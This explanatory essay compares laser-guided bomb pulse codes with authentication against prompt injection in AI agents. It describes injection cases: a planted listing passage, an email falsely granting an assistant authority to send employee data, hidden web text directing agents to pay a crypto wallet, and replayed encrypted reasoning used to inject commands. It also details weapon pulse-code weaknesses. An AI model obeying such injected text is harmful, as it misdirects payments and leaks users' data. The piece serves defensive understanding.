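# Coded laser designator pulses and authenticated instructions for AI agents

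## What do a laser-guided bomb and an AI agent have in common?

A laser-guided bomb is a free-falling bomb with a light sensor in its nose and movable fins that steer it toward a spot of laser light on the target. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email, web browsing or payments. Both act on signals from outside, and people other than the operator can send the same kind of signal, so their designers face a common security problem.

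### How a bomb follows a spot of light

The US Air Force tested the first laser-guided bomb, the BOLT-117, in combat in 1968, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *USAF Target Designators and Precision Guided Munitions*. Engineers call the method semi-active laser guidance because the weapon carries a receiver but no laser. An operator in the aircraft that drops the bomb, in a second aircraft, or on the ground marks the target with a laser designator, a device that emits pulses of infrared laser light. The light scatters off the target in many directions, and some of it reaches the seeker, the light sensor and electronics in the weapon's nose. The weapon then flies toward the spot reflecting the light. Newer seekers also rely on a separate operator. NSWC Dahlgren Division (2022), a US Navy weapons laboratory, describes a low-cost model that works with an operator who points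 a pulsing infrared laser.

*Laser Guided Bombs*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how these bombs are steered. At first the bomb falls along the path the aircraft gave it. Once reflected laser light reaches the seeker, an array of photodiodes (small light detectors) registers where the laser spot lies relative to the bomb's line of flight, and a computer moves the fins to bring the two into line. The bomb needs no electronic link to the aircraft, so after release people steer it only through the spot of light.

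The photodiode in a laser-guided bomb's seeker responds to infrared light of the right wavelength, whoever sent it. On a battlefield, that light may come from an enemy's laser or from another unit's designator marking a different target, and FAS notes that smoke can scatter a beam and create false targets. The seeker has to follow only one designator's light, so crews set the same pulse code, a timing pattern for the flashes, in the seeker and the designator beforehand.

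Tactical Air Command's *Laser Guided Bombs* (1985), a joint manual of the US armed services, lists four basic requirements. The designator and seeker must use the same code, the designator must be on at the right time, the weapon must be released within its reach, and the attack must come from a direction where the seeker can detect enough reflected light. Only the code concerns whose light the seeker follows. Correctly coded light from the proper designator can still misdirect a weapon, because grass or leaves just in front of the designator may reflect enough energy for the seeker to lock on to the designator's own position, where its crew is. The manual's remedy is to hide the designator from the seeker behind terrain, vegetation, a blanket or a tarp.

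### What an agent reads

A language model takes in text and produces more of it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as language models that autonomously use tools in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, for instance to open a mailbox. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model already has. The model then runs again on the longer text and writes either another request or its final answer.

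A model's context is all the text it is given to produce its next output. An agent's context includes the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the conversation history, and whatever the tools have fetched, such as web pages, emails, and files. The developer and the user wrote some of this text, but anyone could have written a fetched web page.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and written by David C, one of its technical directors, explains the resulting weakness. A well-built database receives its commands and its data separately, so it never executes the data, whatever the data contains. A language model has no such internal division and predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can label some of the text as data and train a model to give their instructions priority,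 but this adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, coined the term in September 2022 (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain*). At first the attacker was the user, who typed a message into a company's chatbot that overrode the company's instructions. This form is now known as direct injection. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) mentions a customer who got a car dealership's chatbot to sell a car for one dollar.

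In indirect injection, which appeared in 2023, the user is the victim. The attacker has no access to the agent but writes something the agent will later read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a harmless example. A user asks an AI to research apartments that meet certain criteria. Someone has added a passage to one listing, meant to make the AI choose that listing regardless of the user's preferences. When the AI opens the page, the passage enters the context alongside the user's criteria, and if the model follows it, the user gets a poor recommendation. The attacker need not know the user exists. Brodt and colleagues point out that one doctored page can reach every user whose application retrieves it. NIST, the US standards agency, calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it leads an agent into harmful actions.

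*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" for both direct and indirect injection. The distinction matters for authentication because in a direct injection the attacker is the party whose messages the agent is supposed to accept, so proof of who sent the message would not help.

The newest models resist injection far better than those of 2023. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, records a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which all 720 attempts failed against three of its models running with an automatic check on risky actions. In another trial, strangers sent some 6,000 emails to one man's AI assistant to extract a secret, and none succeeded. Yet Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that in June 2026 Ariel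 Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists the indirect kind among the novel risks of agents. These warnings are consistent with the good results, because the tests covered only the attacks that were tried. The 720 attempts drew on 72 prepared scenarios, and an attacker with time and knowledge of the defence can look for others. Willison finds the results impressive but still advises against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

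### Commands on a shared line

Engineers have made this mistake before. According to Schneier, AT&T's telephone switches in the 1960s took commands from tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free, and a phone hacker named John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. Others imitated the tones that signalled a coin dropping, or the tones that repair equipment used. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated, or try to keep them secret. This might defeat a particular trick, but callers could still put any sound on the line, so other tricks remained possible. Signaling System 7, a standard of the 1980s, fixed the problem by moving the commands to a separate channel, where callers' sounds could not affect the switch.

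CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, also uses the American phone network to explain what is wrong with language models, and adds a story about an actor. A colleague slipped a promise of marriage into the actor's copy of the script, and the actor spoke the line on set. Is the actor bound by it? The words were those of a real vow, but nothing in them showed who had written them or whether anybody meant them.

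The seeker, the telephone switch and the agent are vulnerable in roughly the same way, because each acts on signals that arrive over a channel others can also use. AT&T first changed its signal so that an imitator had more to learn, and eventually moved it off the shared channel. Schneier sees no way at present to make the same separation in a language model, because the model is useful because what it reads can affect what it does. A bomb's designer can't separate the signal either, since the seeker has to find a spot of light on a target in the open, where anyone can shine one. Another option is to leave the commands on the shared channel and attach to each one a proof of origin that an outsider cannot produce.

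### Five protections that people confuse

People tend to call any such proof a "code" or say that the signal is "encrypted". These words mean different things, and neither means proof of origin. We need to distinguish five terms.

- Coding gives a signal an agreed form, so that a receiver can pick it out from others. Two neighbours set their baby monitors to different channels and each hears only their own child, though nothing stops either of them from switching over.
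- Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. A messaging app scrambles a chat, and the phone company that carries it sees gibberish.
- Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A wax seal across an envelope shows whose ring pressed it, and it breaks if someone opens the letter.
- Protection against replay stops a genuine message from working again at a time or place its author did not intend. An usher scans a concert ticket at the door, and a perfect photocopy of it is worthless five minutes later.
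- Authorisation is a decision that a given party may take a given action. A hotel clerk who has checked a guest's passport knows exactly who the guest is, and still will not hand over the key to somebody else's room.

A system can have one of these and lack the next. Willison describes a case from August 2026, in a paper called *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were returning their models' hidden reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks, which a customer's software could send back with a later request. Outsiders could not read a block, but nothing tied it to the session, user or model it came from, and all the models in one family shared a key. The researchers sent a block from a strong model to a weaker one in the same family and got it to write out the contents in plain text. They also injected commands by leading a model to reason about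 sending a file to an outside server, then feeding the encrypted reasoning to another model. Models were much more likely to follow instructions that arrived in this form. The attacks worked without breaking the encryption because the companies had not protected the blocks against replay. After the researchers reported the problem, the same attacks stopped working.

An AI agent can just as easily mistake a claim of authorisation for authorisation itself. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers had reported the year before. It is disguised as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. Partway down, the attacker claims that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles, and asks it to submit a name and address to an outside system. The attacker had no power to grant that authorisation,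 but the attack worked half the time in tests with one particular request from the user.

### Paying an invoice

A user tells an AI agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The agent has to read the email and the invoice to find the amount and the account number, and either one may contain a stranger's instruction to pay a different account.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar errand, in which an agent gathers the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department, but one file contains instructions to read other files and send them to an attacker. Attackers have also begun to target payments on the open web. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen them use prompt injection to any significant extent, but by July 2026 the security company Zscaler had documented two live campaigns. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026)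 describes both. One used a fake software documentation page, where text hidden from human visitors instructed AI agents to buy a three-dollar licence key and gave them steps for paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 language models, and the agent paid when using four of them.

The second campaign imitated a cryptocurrency service called DeBank, using hidden text that claimed the fake site was the authoritative one. Two models rated the fake as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank, but none did when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. The test was small, Zscaler sells security products, and the models only judged a website, with no payment involved. Still, the result suggests that a reliable sign of where something came from can change what a model does with it.

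For the invoice, the sign could be a digital signature on the user's instruction. Only the holder of a private key can compute the signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check it, so the stranger could not forge one. But the agent must read the invoice to pay it, and the user did not write the invoice. Can cryptographic authentication protect an AI agent from injected commands in anything like the way a pulse code keeps a seeker on its own designator's light?

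## How does the seeker pick out its own designator's pulses?

The US Air Force first used a laser-guided bomb in combat on 23 May 1968, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation. The 433rd Tactical Fighter Squadron dropped it, and modified F-4D fighters marked the target with lasers. The aircraft flew from Ubon in Thailand, and the combat trial lasted until August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Texas Instruments BOLT-117 Laser Guided Bomb*, an officer in the back seat of an F-4 aimed the designator by hand and had trouble keeping it on the target in flight. Even so, the museum reports that almost half of the laser-guided bombs the Air Force dropped in the Southeast Asia War hit their targets directly, and most of the others landed within 25 feet.

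A seeker can easily pick out its own designator's pulses when no other designator is working nearby. *Method and system for pulse interval modulation*, a patent application of July 1972 by Bayston, Weidler and colleagues at the aerospace company Martin Marietta, addresses a harder case, in which several designators are working in the same area and an enemy is trying to mislead the seeker. Their method uses the timing of the flashes to identify the right designator, as did the simpler codes the US services were using by 1985.

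### Short flashes and long gaps

Isser (2020), in *Compact Laser Designators (LDs) for Mini Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs)*, gives typical figures for military designators as of March 2020. They emit light at a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres, which is invisible to the human eye, in pulses lasting about 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). At 20 pulses a second, the gap between pulses is about 50 milliseconds, or 2.5 million times the length of a pulse. Pulses from different designators are much alike, so the seeker distinguishes them by the length of the gaps.

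The gaps between pulses are almost unchanged when they reach the seeker. A bomb travelling at 250 metres a second gets 12.5 metres closer to the target in the 50 milliseconds between two pulses, so the second pulse arrives about 40 nanoseconds early. The designator's own timing may vary by a hundred times as much, since Isser gives its pulse-to-pulse stability as 4 microseconds (millionths of a second).

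When a flash reaches the seeker, its photodiodes produce a brief electrical pulse. The electronics use that pulse to measure the light's direction and arrival time, and the arrival time determines whether they use the direction for steering. Suppose a crew has set a seeker for ten pulses a second. Once the electronics have found a series of pulses at that rate, the next one is due 100 milliseconds after the last. The electronics open a short time window around that moment and steer only by a pulse that falls inside it. A flash from another designator 60 milliseconds after the last pulse still produces a signal in the photodiodes, but the electronics discard it, so it does not move the fins.

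This works only if the photodiodes register the flash. Isser says the signal must be at least seven times as strong as the noise throughout the flight. The 1985 joint manual, available online from FAS, warns that a cracked or pitted seeker dome may let in so much sunlight that the laser spot no longer stands out. This is most likely just after sunrise or just before sunset.

In *Joint Laser Interoperability, Tomorrow's Answer to Precision Engagement*, a paper from about 2001, US Air Force officer Neuenswander compares the code to Morse, with the laser sending dot-dash-dot and the weapon set to the same letters. The comparison is loose for most of the codes in this section. All the flashes have the same length, and a pulse repetition frequency (PRF) code, in which the pulses come at one fixed rate, is closer to a metronome. Designators on different PRF codes pulse at different rates.

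### The code numbers of 1985

Under the system in the 1985 manual, soldiers and aircrew set a number, and each number stands for one rate in pulses per second. The digits run from 1 to 8. Some equipment, such as the Army's ground designators and its Copperhead artillery shell, took three digits, from 111 to 788. Other equipment, such as Paveway bombs, took four, from 1111 to 1788.

The two kinds worked together because the first digit of a four-digit code was always 1 and carried no information. A ground team with its designator on 657 could guide a bomb set to 1657. We can therefore count the settings from the last three digits. The first of these can be anything from 1 to 7, and each of the other two anything from 1 to 8:

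7 × 8 × 8 = 448

Three digits of eight values each would give 512 combinations, but the range stops at 788, which leaves out the 64 that begin with 8.

With so many rates in use, the timing has to be precise. If, for example, the 448 settings had gaps spread evenly between 50 and 100 milliseconds (20 to 10 pulses a second), neighbouring codes would differ by about 112 microseconds per gap. A designator whose timing varied by that much from one pulse to the next could match a neighbouring code, whereas a variation of 4 microseconds would do no harm.

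Lower codes had faster pulses, which gave the seeker more chances to find the spot in the short time available. Operators kept the laser on only briefly, to save the battery and to avoid giving away their position. For Paveway I and II bombs that an aircraft tossed upward from low altitude, the manual restricted marking to the last ten seconds of flight, because a bomb that picked up the spot earlier could turn down too soon and fall short. In ten seconds, a designator flashes 200 times at 20 pulses a second but 100 times at 10. Faster pulses also drained the battery faster, so the manual advised reserving low codes for the most important targets and the most difficult conditions.

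### Who got which code

A seeker cannot tell two designators apart if both use its code. Under the 1985 manual, two operators in different places could mark the same high-priority target on the same code, so that the weapon still had a spot to follow if one laser failed or a moving target hid one of the spots. The seeker would follow whichever reflection was stronger. If two teams accidentally used the same code for different targets, this could send a bomb to the wrong one.

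To prevent this, commanders handed out codes from the top down. Under the 1985 manual, the joint force headquarters had overall responsibility, and each service received a block of codes to divide among its artillery, naval gun and aviation units. These units passed smaller blocks to the units below them, which assigned codes to individual missions and changed them from time to time. In the Army, a corps-level staff watched for units working near the boundary between two divisions, where neighbours might otherwise use the same code. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Laser Designation Operations* (May 1999), the operations officer of a joint task force allocated codes to its components, which divided them further. Even then, according to the manual, codes were not fully compatible across all equipment.

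According to the 1985 manual, nobody could change a bomb's code once the aircraft was in the air. Ground crews set the code before take-off and told the pilot. On arrival, the pilot radioed it to a forward air controller, the person who directs air attacks for the troops below, who made sure that the designator operator had set the same code. If the crews might not be able to talk to each other, everyone had to learn the codes before the mission. A helicopter crew, however, could change a Hellfire missile's code from the cockpit to match a designator already in place.

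The manual gives two reasons for coding the pulses. Different codes let one or more aircraft attack several targets at almost the same time, with each weapon following its own spot. In a passage on Hellfire, the manual also says that coding "counters the use of simple enemy laser countermeasures" and keeps the seeker off other reflected laser light. For example, most pulses from an enemy laser flashing at an arbitrary rate would miss the time windows. Codes did nothing against smoke, which the manual also said to expect from the Soviet Union and its allies.

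The weakness of a fixed rate is that anyone who detects two successive flashes can measure the gap and work out when every later flash will come.

### Codes with uneven gaps

The Martin Marietta engineers proposed varying the gaps between pulses. In a pulse interval modulation (PIM) code, the gaps differ in length and follow a set order that repeats after a long cycle. The patent office granted the patents only in 1991, almost nineteen years after the first application. Bayston (1991) explains the principle with a small example in *Pulse code recognition method and system*, the companion patent on the receiver.

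For example, four possible gaps between pulses, A, B, C and D, could last 90, 95, 100 and 105 milliseconds. They form sixteen ordered pairs, from AA to DD. Bayston arranges these pairs into four codes so that each pair occurs in only one code and only once in that code's cycle.

| Code | Order of gaps | Gaps in milliseconds | Pairs of neighbouring gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B D C | 90, 95, 105, 100 | AB, BD, DC, CA |
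| 2 | A C D B | 90, 100, 105, 95 | AC, CD, DB, BA |
| 3 | B B C C | 95, 95, 100, 100 | BB, BC, CC, CB |
| 4 | A A D D | 90, 90, 105, 105 | AA, AD, DD, DA |

Suppose a seeker is set to code 1 and its photodiodes register a flash, a second one 95 milliseconds later, and a third 105 milliseconds after that. The first gap is not enough to identify the code, because it occurs in codes 1, 2 and 3. The two gaps together form the pair BD, which occurs only in code 1. The pair also shows the position in the cycle, so the electronics can predict that the next flash will come after another 100 milliseconds. If the second gap had been 100 milliseconds, the pair would have been BC. The seeker would then have rejected the light as coming from a designator on code 3.

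Three successive pulses are therefore enough to identify a code, however long its cycle. *I* different gaps give *I*² pairs, and if each code uses up *L* of them, there can be up to *I*²/*L* codes. In the example, that is 16/4 = 4.

The full design in Bayston and colleagues has 256 possible gaps between pulses, ranging from 87.3 to 112.8 milliseconds in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A cycle contains 254 gaps, so it lasts about 25 seconds. A seeker that receives laser light only for the last ten seconds of its flight never receives a whole cycle, which is why recognition from three pulses matters so much.

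The engineers avoided storing 256 separate codes of 254 gaps each, which would have taken a lot of memory for electronics of the early 1970s. The possible gaps can be numbered from 0 to 255 and placed around a circle. Every code follows the same list of steps around the circle, but from a different starting point. No two steps in the list have the same length, so the step between two successive gaps gives the position in the list. Working back from that position gives the starting point, which identifies the code.

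The cycle has 254 steps because it must end where it began so that it can repeat. The steps from 1 to 255 add up to 32,640, or 127 and a half turns of the circle, so using all of them would end the cycle half a turn from its start. Leaving out the step of 128, which is half a turn, makes the total exactly 127 turns.

The same device could also produce PRF codes by repeating one gap indefinitely instead of moving around the circle. A three-digit switch with eight values per digit gave 512 settings. The first 256 were PRF codes and the rest were PIM codes.

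### From three pulses to a lock

The patents also describe, circuit by circuit, how the seeker finds the code in the incoming light. The seeker has its own copy of the code generator, set to the same number as the designator's, but it must first determine where the designator is in the 25-second cycle. Trying one position after another until one matched could take longer than the bomb takes to reach the ground.

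The seeker runs its copy of the code 256 times faster than the designator does. One memory holds the last third of a second of received pulses, long enough for any two successive gaps. The code generator feeds the code through a second memory of the same length, and the whole cycle passes through in about a tenth of a second, roughly the time until the next flash arrives. As the code passes, a circuit compares the two memories. When three pulses line up, they identify a pair of gaps and so the designator's place in the cycle.

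The generator then slows to normal speed and stays synchronized with the designator. It predicts when the fourth pulse will arrive and opens a 100-microsecond window around that time. If no pulse arrives in the window, the search continues. If one does, the seeker starts tracking and narrows the window to 25 microseconds. Only pulses that arrive inside the window reach the part of the weapon that steers.

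The gaps between pulses last about 100 milliseconds, so a 25-microsecond window is open for about one four-thousandth of the time. A stray flash from another laser has about that chance of getting through. If a pulse is missing, for instance because dust briefly hides the spot, the window widens back to 100 microseconds. After six missing pulses in a row, the electronics drop the track and return to searching.

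Bayston also considers a device he calls a repeater, which picks up the designator's flashes and sends out copies a little later. The copies have the right gaps between them, so a seeker could lock on to them. To guard against this, the search circuit keeps running after tracking begins. If it finds the same code further along in the cycle than the pulses being tracked, the seeker switches to the pulses that are ahead, since a copy must come after its original. The seeker makes this correction only once per lock.

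Bayston asserts that with a long enough code, duplication becomes "almost impossible", and that countermeasures cannot jam or mislead the receiver. These are an inventor's statements about his own design, and a patent does not need a field trial to support them. He had in mind repeaters and machines that predict a fixed pulse rate, both of which he thought could already exist in the early 1970s. Defeating those two devices would not by itself make uneven gaps between pulses a security measure in the modern sense.

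### What weapons in service use

The patents describe a design but are poor evidence of what any particular bomb contained. The 1985 manual, written more than a decade after Martin Marietta's application, states that all the systems it discusses, including Paveway bombs and Hellfire missiles, used the simpler kind of code, pulse repetition frequency.

Later public sources are consistent with this account but give less detail. *Energy on Target Analysis for Laser Designators* (Bambha and Beekman, 2017) gives the title of NATO's common standard for these codes, STANAG 3733, as "Laser Pulse Repetition Frequencies Used for Target Designation and Weapon Guidance". The edition in force in December 2017 dated from April 2005, and NATO was revising it. In March 2020, Isser still listed compliance with the standard as a requirement for military designators and mentioned two groups of PRF codes, Bands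 I and II. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff dropped the tactical material on laser guidance from a later edition of their publication on fire support, on the grounds that the individual services' manuals already covered it. The detailed procedures for allotting codes described above are therefore those of 1985 and 1999, and today's may differ.

Bambha and Beekman describe a revision that concerned the beam more than the code. The 2005 edition required at least 50 millijoules in each pulse. Lighter designators made for soldiers to carry emit less, so the draft replaced the minimum with a calculation of the range at which a given designator would work with a given weapon. One proposed test required 90 per cent of the laser energy to fall on a target 2.3 metres square for 95 per cent of the engagement. Light that misses the target reflects off whatever is behind it, and because the reflection also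 carries the correct code, it can draw the weapon away from the target.

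## Is the pulse code a cryptographic defence?

No, the pulse codes on public record are not encryption, and they authenticate the sender of the light only weakly. A seeker set to one code rejects light with any other timing, but the timing is the whole code, and the designator reveals it to every sensor its light reaches. A seeker that checks only the timing cannot distinguish its own designator from another laser with the same timing.

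### Where the belief in encryption comes from

Encryption hides the content of a message, but a designator's beam has almost no content to hide. The seeker needs only the direction and timing of each flash, and the direction depends only on where the spot is, so it isn't encoded in the light. Any suitable infrared sensor with a view of the spot can register the same flashes.

*Apparatus and Method for Remotely Selecting the Fuse Mode* (Janik, 2022), a patent owned by the defence company BAE Systems, uses the beam as a one-way link from the operators to the weapon, sending a setting for the warhead's fuse. In the main example, the designator sends its flashes in groups, and the spacing between groups represents the setting. This is another code, and the example has no key, so anyone who knew the scheme could also read the setting.

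The pulse code is easily mistaken for a cryptographic defence because engineers talk about codes, encoders and decoders, and their writing often links codes with security. According to the 1985 joint manual, which FAS hosts online, crews could use coding "effectively and securely" with laser-guided bombs, and the codes of one small Army drone, the Aquila, were classified. *Low SWaP Laser Designators for Mini-UAVs and Handheld Targeting Systems*, an article from the US defence information centre DSIAC, also mentions "secure and uninterrupted designation" under NATO's standard codes.

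The pulse rate is a shared secret. Janik describes it as a "frequency of the day", which operators set in the weapon and keep from hostile forces. It is like a password that sentries at a camp change every night. The password gives a sentry some reason to trust the person who speaks it, but it does not encrypt their conversation, and anyone who overhears the password can repeat it.

The 1985 manual uses the word "authentication" for radio messages. Laser operators had to carry authentication material to confirm who was speaking when one service contacted another. Crews often agreed on the pulse code by radio, so authentication helped to protect that choice. For the light itself, they relied on setting the same code at both ends.

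### Nine bits against 128

One difference between a pulse code and a modern cryptographic check is size. To authenticate a message with a shared key, the sender's computer calculates a short number, the authentication tag, from the message and the secret key. The receiver's computer repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and accepts the message if the tags match. Tags are commonly 128 bits long.

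The 1985 system had 448 settings. Nine bits give 512 combinations, so choosing a setting amounts to slightly less than nine bits:

log₂ 448 ≈ 8.8

Someone who picked a pulse code at random would have a 1 in 448 chance of being right. A 128-bit tag has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about 10²² years.

A PIM code is much easier to guess than its uneven gaps suggest. In the Martin Marietta design, a cycle has 254 gaps, each with 256 possible lengths, which allows 2²⁰³² forms. Bayston and colleagues used only 256 of them, so anyone who knows the design has only eight bits to guess.

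The inventors called the spacing "pseudo-random" because it appears random but isn't. Modern cryptography uses the word more strictly: a sequence is pseudo-random only if nobody without the key can distinguish it from a truly random one using any practical amount of computing. Cryptographers also assume that an enemy will obtain the equipment and study it, a principle that dates back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in the 1880s. The Martin Marietta codes do not meet that standard, because anyone who studies the design can learn all 256 of them.

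### A secret sent with every flash

More settings would not fix the main weakness, which is that the designator sends its code in the open with every pulse, so nobody has to guess it. India's defence research agency, DRDO, has built a device that reads the code from the laser light, with no connection to the designator's electronics. According to DRDO's *PRF Code Laser Designator*, crews can use the device to confirm that their designator's code matches the one in the seeker. It displays the code after less than a second of exposure to the laser. It covers rates from 5 to 100 pulses a second and weighs 3.75 kilograms with its battery.

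DRDO made the reader for friendly designators. Reading an enemy's code in battle would be harder, because the light may be faint and the laser may be on for only a few seconds. But the reader works without a key, which it could not do if the code were encrypted.

Uneven gaps between pulses add little delay. By the figures in the Martin Marietta patent, two successive gaps together last between 175 and 226 milliseconds, so the three pulses that identify a PIM code arrive in about a fifth of a second. Any other receiver with the same list of codes can recognise the code as fast as the seeker can.

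A recording of a fixed pulse code contains the secret itself. An authentication tag also travels in the open, but a copied tag is valid for only one message. Producing a valid tag for a different message takes the key, which the sender never transmits, so someone who has recorded a thousand tags still cannot compute the next one.

### What the code keeps out

The code is still useful because much of the other laser light on a battlefield does not imitate it. Most pulses from a nearby vehicle's rangefinder, or from a friendly designator using another code, arrive outside the seeker's time windows.

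Crews in 1985 depended on this separation. Under the joint manual, a helicopter could fire Hellfire missiles one after another as fast as possible while several designators marked different targets. Each designator had its own code, and the crew set each missile to one of those codes.

Engineers test seekers for the same ability. Electronics For You's *Precision-Guided Munitions*, a magazine article, describes a two-step test. Engineers first shine light with the wrong code at the seeker, then shine the right and wrong codes together to see whether it stays locked on the right one.

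Interference that makes no attempt to match the code can still get through when a pulse happens to arrive inside a window. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding technique of laser-guided pseudo-random coded signals*, built a decoder with narrow windows and tested it against one such kind of interference. The windows reduced the probability of interference to 50 per cent. The researchers consider this an effective improvement, but it is far from the near-certainty people expect of a cryptographic check.

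### The right code on the wrong surface

Even a perfectly secret code would identify the source of the light but carry no information about where the light lands.

Under the 1985 manual, a helicopter crew could also launch two or more Hellfires on the same code, about eight seconds apart. When the first missile hit, the designator operator moved the spot smoothly to the next target, and the next missile followed it there. The code stayed the same, so only the operator's aim determined which target each missile hit.

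Light can also land in the wrong place by accident, because a laser beam widens with distance. In the manual's example, a beam makes a spot one metre wide at 1,000 metres and three metres wide at 3,000 metres, where it just covers a box three metres across. On a smaller or more distant target, some of the light spills past the edges.

This spillover can matter more than its share of the beam suggests, because surfaces reflect very different amounts of light. The 1999 manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives 2 to 30 per cent for dirty olive-drab metal and 30 to 70 per cent for vegetation. If a vehicle reflects 10 per cent and the bushes behind it reflect 50 per cent, the bushes need only one-sixth of the beam to send back as much light as the vehicle. The manual therefore advises planners to keep the spot to no more than half the target's surface.

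The 1999 manual is also more cautious about light reflecting close to the designator. The earlier warning covered grass and leaves. The Joint Chiefs added that matter suspended in the air can scatter enough light to attract a seeker even on a clear day, and that screening the designator may not prevent this. In some cases, laser spot trackers, sensors that show a pilot where the spot is, had shifted from the target to the designator while the aircraft was inside the recommended attack zone. Turning the laser off after the weapon's release would not necessarily protect the troops beside it, because the weapon would keep flying without guidance.

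Cryptographic timing would not prevent any of these errors. An authentication tag depends on every word of the message, so altering a word makes the check fail. A pulse code does not depend on where the spot falls, so light reflected from a bush beside the target would pass any test of origin, because it did come from the right designator. The Joint Chiefs instructed aircrews to confirm the target by some additional means, such as a description or a mark made without a laser.

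### Codes tied to a clock

Some engineers have tried to make the timing harder to imitate by tying it to the time of day. Williams (2010), in *Absolute Time Encoded Semi-Active Laser Designation*, a patent owned by the US defence company Raytheon, proposes synchronising the designator's and receiver's clocks, for example through GPS satellites. A radio message sets when the light should arrive, and the receiver accepts only flashes in a narrow window around that time. If the window is narrow enough, a single flash can verify the designator.

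The window must allow for clock errors and for the light's travel time, which is about 3.3 microseconds per kilometre. Light that travels 13 kilometres from the designator to the target and on to the weapon arrives 43 microseconds after it left. Unless the system corrects for distance, the window must be wide enough to cover the shortest and longest possible paths.

Williams's main aim was to use fewer pulses, which would permit lighter lasers and expose their operators for less time. However, one brief group of pulses can point out a target but cannot steer a weapon all the way to it, so the weapon would need another form of guidance for the rest of its flight. The check also depends on the radio message that sets the time, and that message needs its own authentication.

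In *Research of laser encoding method based on time-controlled pulse interval* (2016), Miao, Zhao and colleagues derive the whole sequence of gaps between pulses from the clock. The researchers, from an electronic equipment test centre in Luoyang, China, argue that existing codes are too regular and that an opponent's equipment can generally recognise them within one or two seconds. They state this in their introduction and do not test it.

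At the start of every second, their encoder takes the time from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, and writes it as a six-digit number, so that 09:01:07 becomes 090107. This number is the seed, or starting value, of a random-number generator. Such a generator always produces the same output from the same seed. For a designator that averages ten pulses a second, it produces ten numbers *r* between −5,000 and +5,000, and each one sets a gap:

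gap = 100,000 + *r* microseconds

The gaps therefore last between 95 and 105 milliseconds. A second later, the time has changed, so the generator produces ten new gaps. A seeker with a synchronised clock and the same generator could calculate the gaps and open its windows at the right moments without first recognising a pattern in the light.

Miao and colleagues built the encoder and measured 20,000 gaps between pulses in its electrical output. The gaps differed from the calculated values by an average of 29 nanoseconds, which is far more precise than the method requires. They left the decoder for later work, so the experiment did not test whether a seeker could follow the code.

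The method comes closer to authentication than a fixed pulse code does. The gaps between pulses change from one second to the next instead of repeating as they do in a PRF code, and a recording has the wrong timing a minute later. This gives some protection against replay.

The method has no secret key. Anyone with a clock can get the time, which a comment in the published algorithm calls a "key seed". An outsider would lack only the generator, and every designator and seeker would have to contain a copy. The researchers suggest basing the generator on the random-number functions in MATLAB or C++ libraries. Programmers mostly use those functions for simulations, where numbers have to be well spread but need not be hard to predict.

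The seed is also small. There is one possible seed for each second of the day, which makes 86,400, or less than 17 bits. The seed leaves out the date, so the algorithm as published would produce the same gaps at the same time every day, although the researchers describe the code as having no period.

The usual remedy is to combine the time with a secret key. Many banking and email apps do this to generate six-digit login codes that change every 30 seconds. The app calculates the code from the clock and a key it shares with the server, using a function that does not reveal the key. Someone who knows the method and has seen earlier codes still cannot work out the next one. Pulse timing could use the same principle. If each gap between pulses could take any of 256 lengths, as in the Martin Marietta design, it would carry eight bits, and 16 gaps would carry 128 bits in about 1.6 seconds.

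Such a code would be hard to predict, but a flash would still prove only that it had arrived at about the right time. A copy made quickly enough might do the same, so the width of the timing window would still matter. The code would also be correct if the laser spot fell on the wrong surface.

### What is known about weapons in service

No public evidence shows that any laser-guided weapon in service uses cryptographic pulse timing. A US Air Force call for proposals suggests that the codes in use in 2023 could be improved. The contracts database HigherGov lists the call as *Next-Generation SAL Pulse Code* (SAL stands for semi-active laser), with an opening date of 20 September 2023 and a deadline of 18 October. According to a summary of what appears to be the same call on Sweetspot, a website covering government tenders, the Air Force wanted better protection against spoofing, the sending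 of a false signal that a receiver takes for a genuine one. The weapon was to keep following the original code even if an adversary measured it in real time.

The new code also had to work as well as simple codes, remain compatible with other common codes, and rely mainly on software changes. The Air Force ruled out cumbersome logistics too. That condition would affect any system with secret keys, because someone has to deliver the keys to every designator and weapon, keep them from the enemy, and replace them after a loss.

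The Air Force would have had little reason to ask for a new code if the codes in service had already met these requirements. The call is still only indirect evidence, because armed forces classify such details and a weapon with cryptographic timing could exist without any public record.

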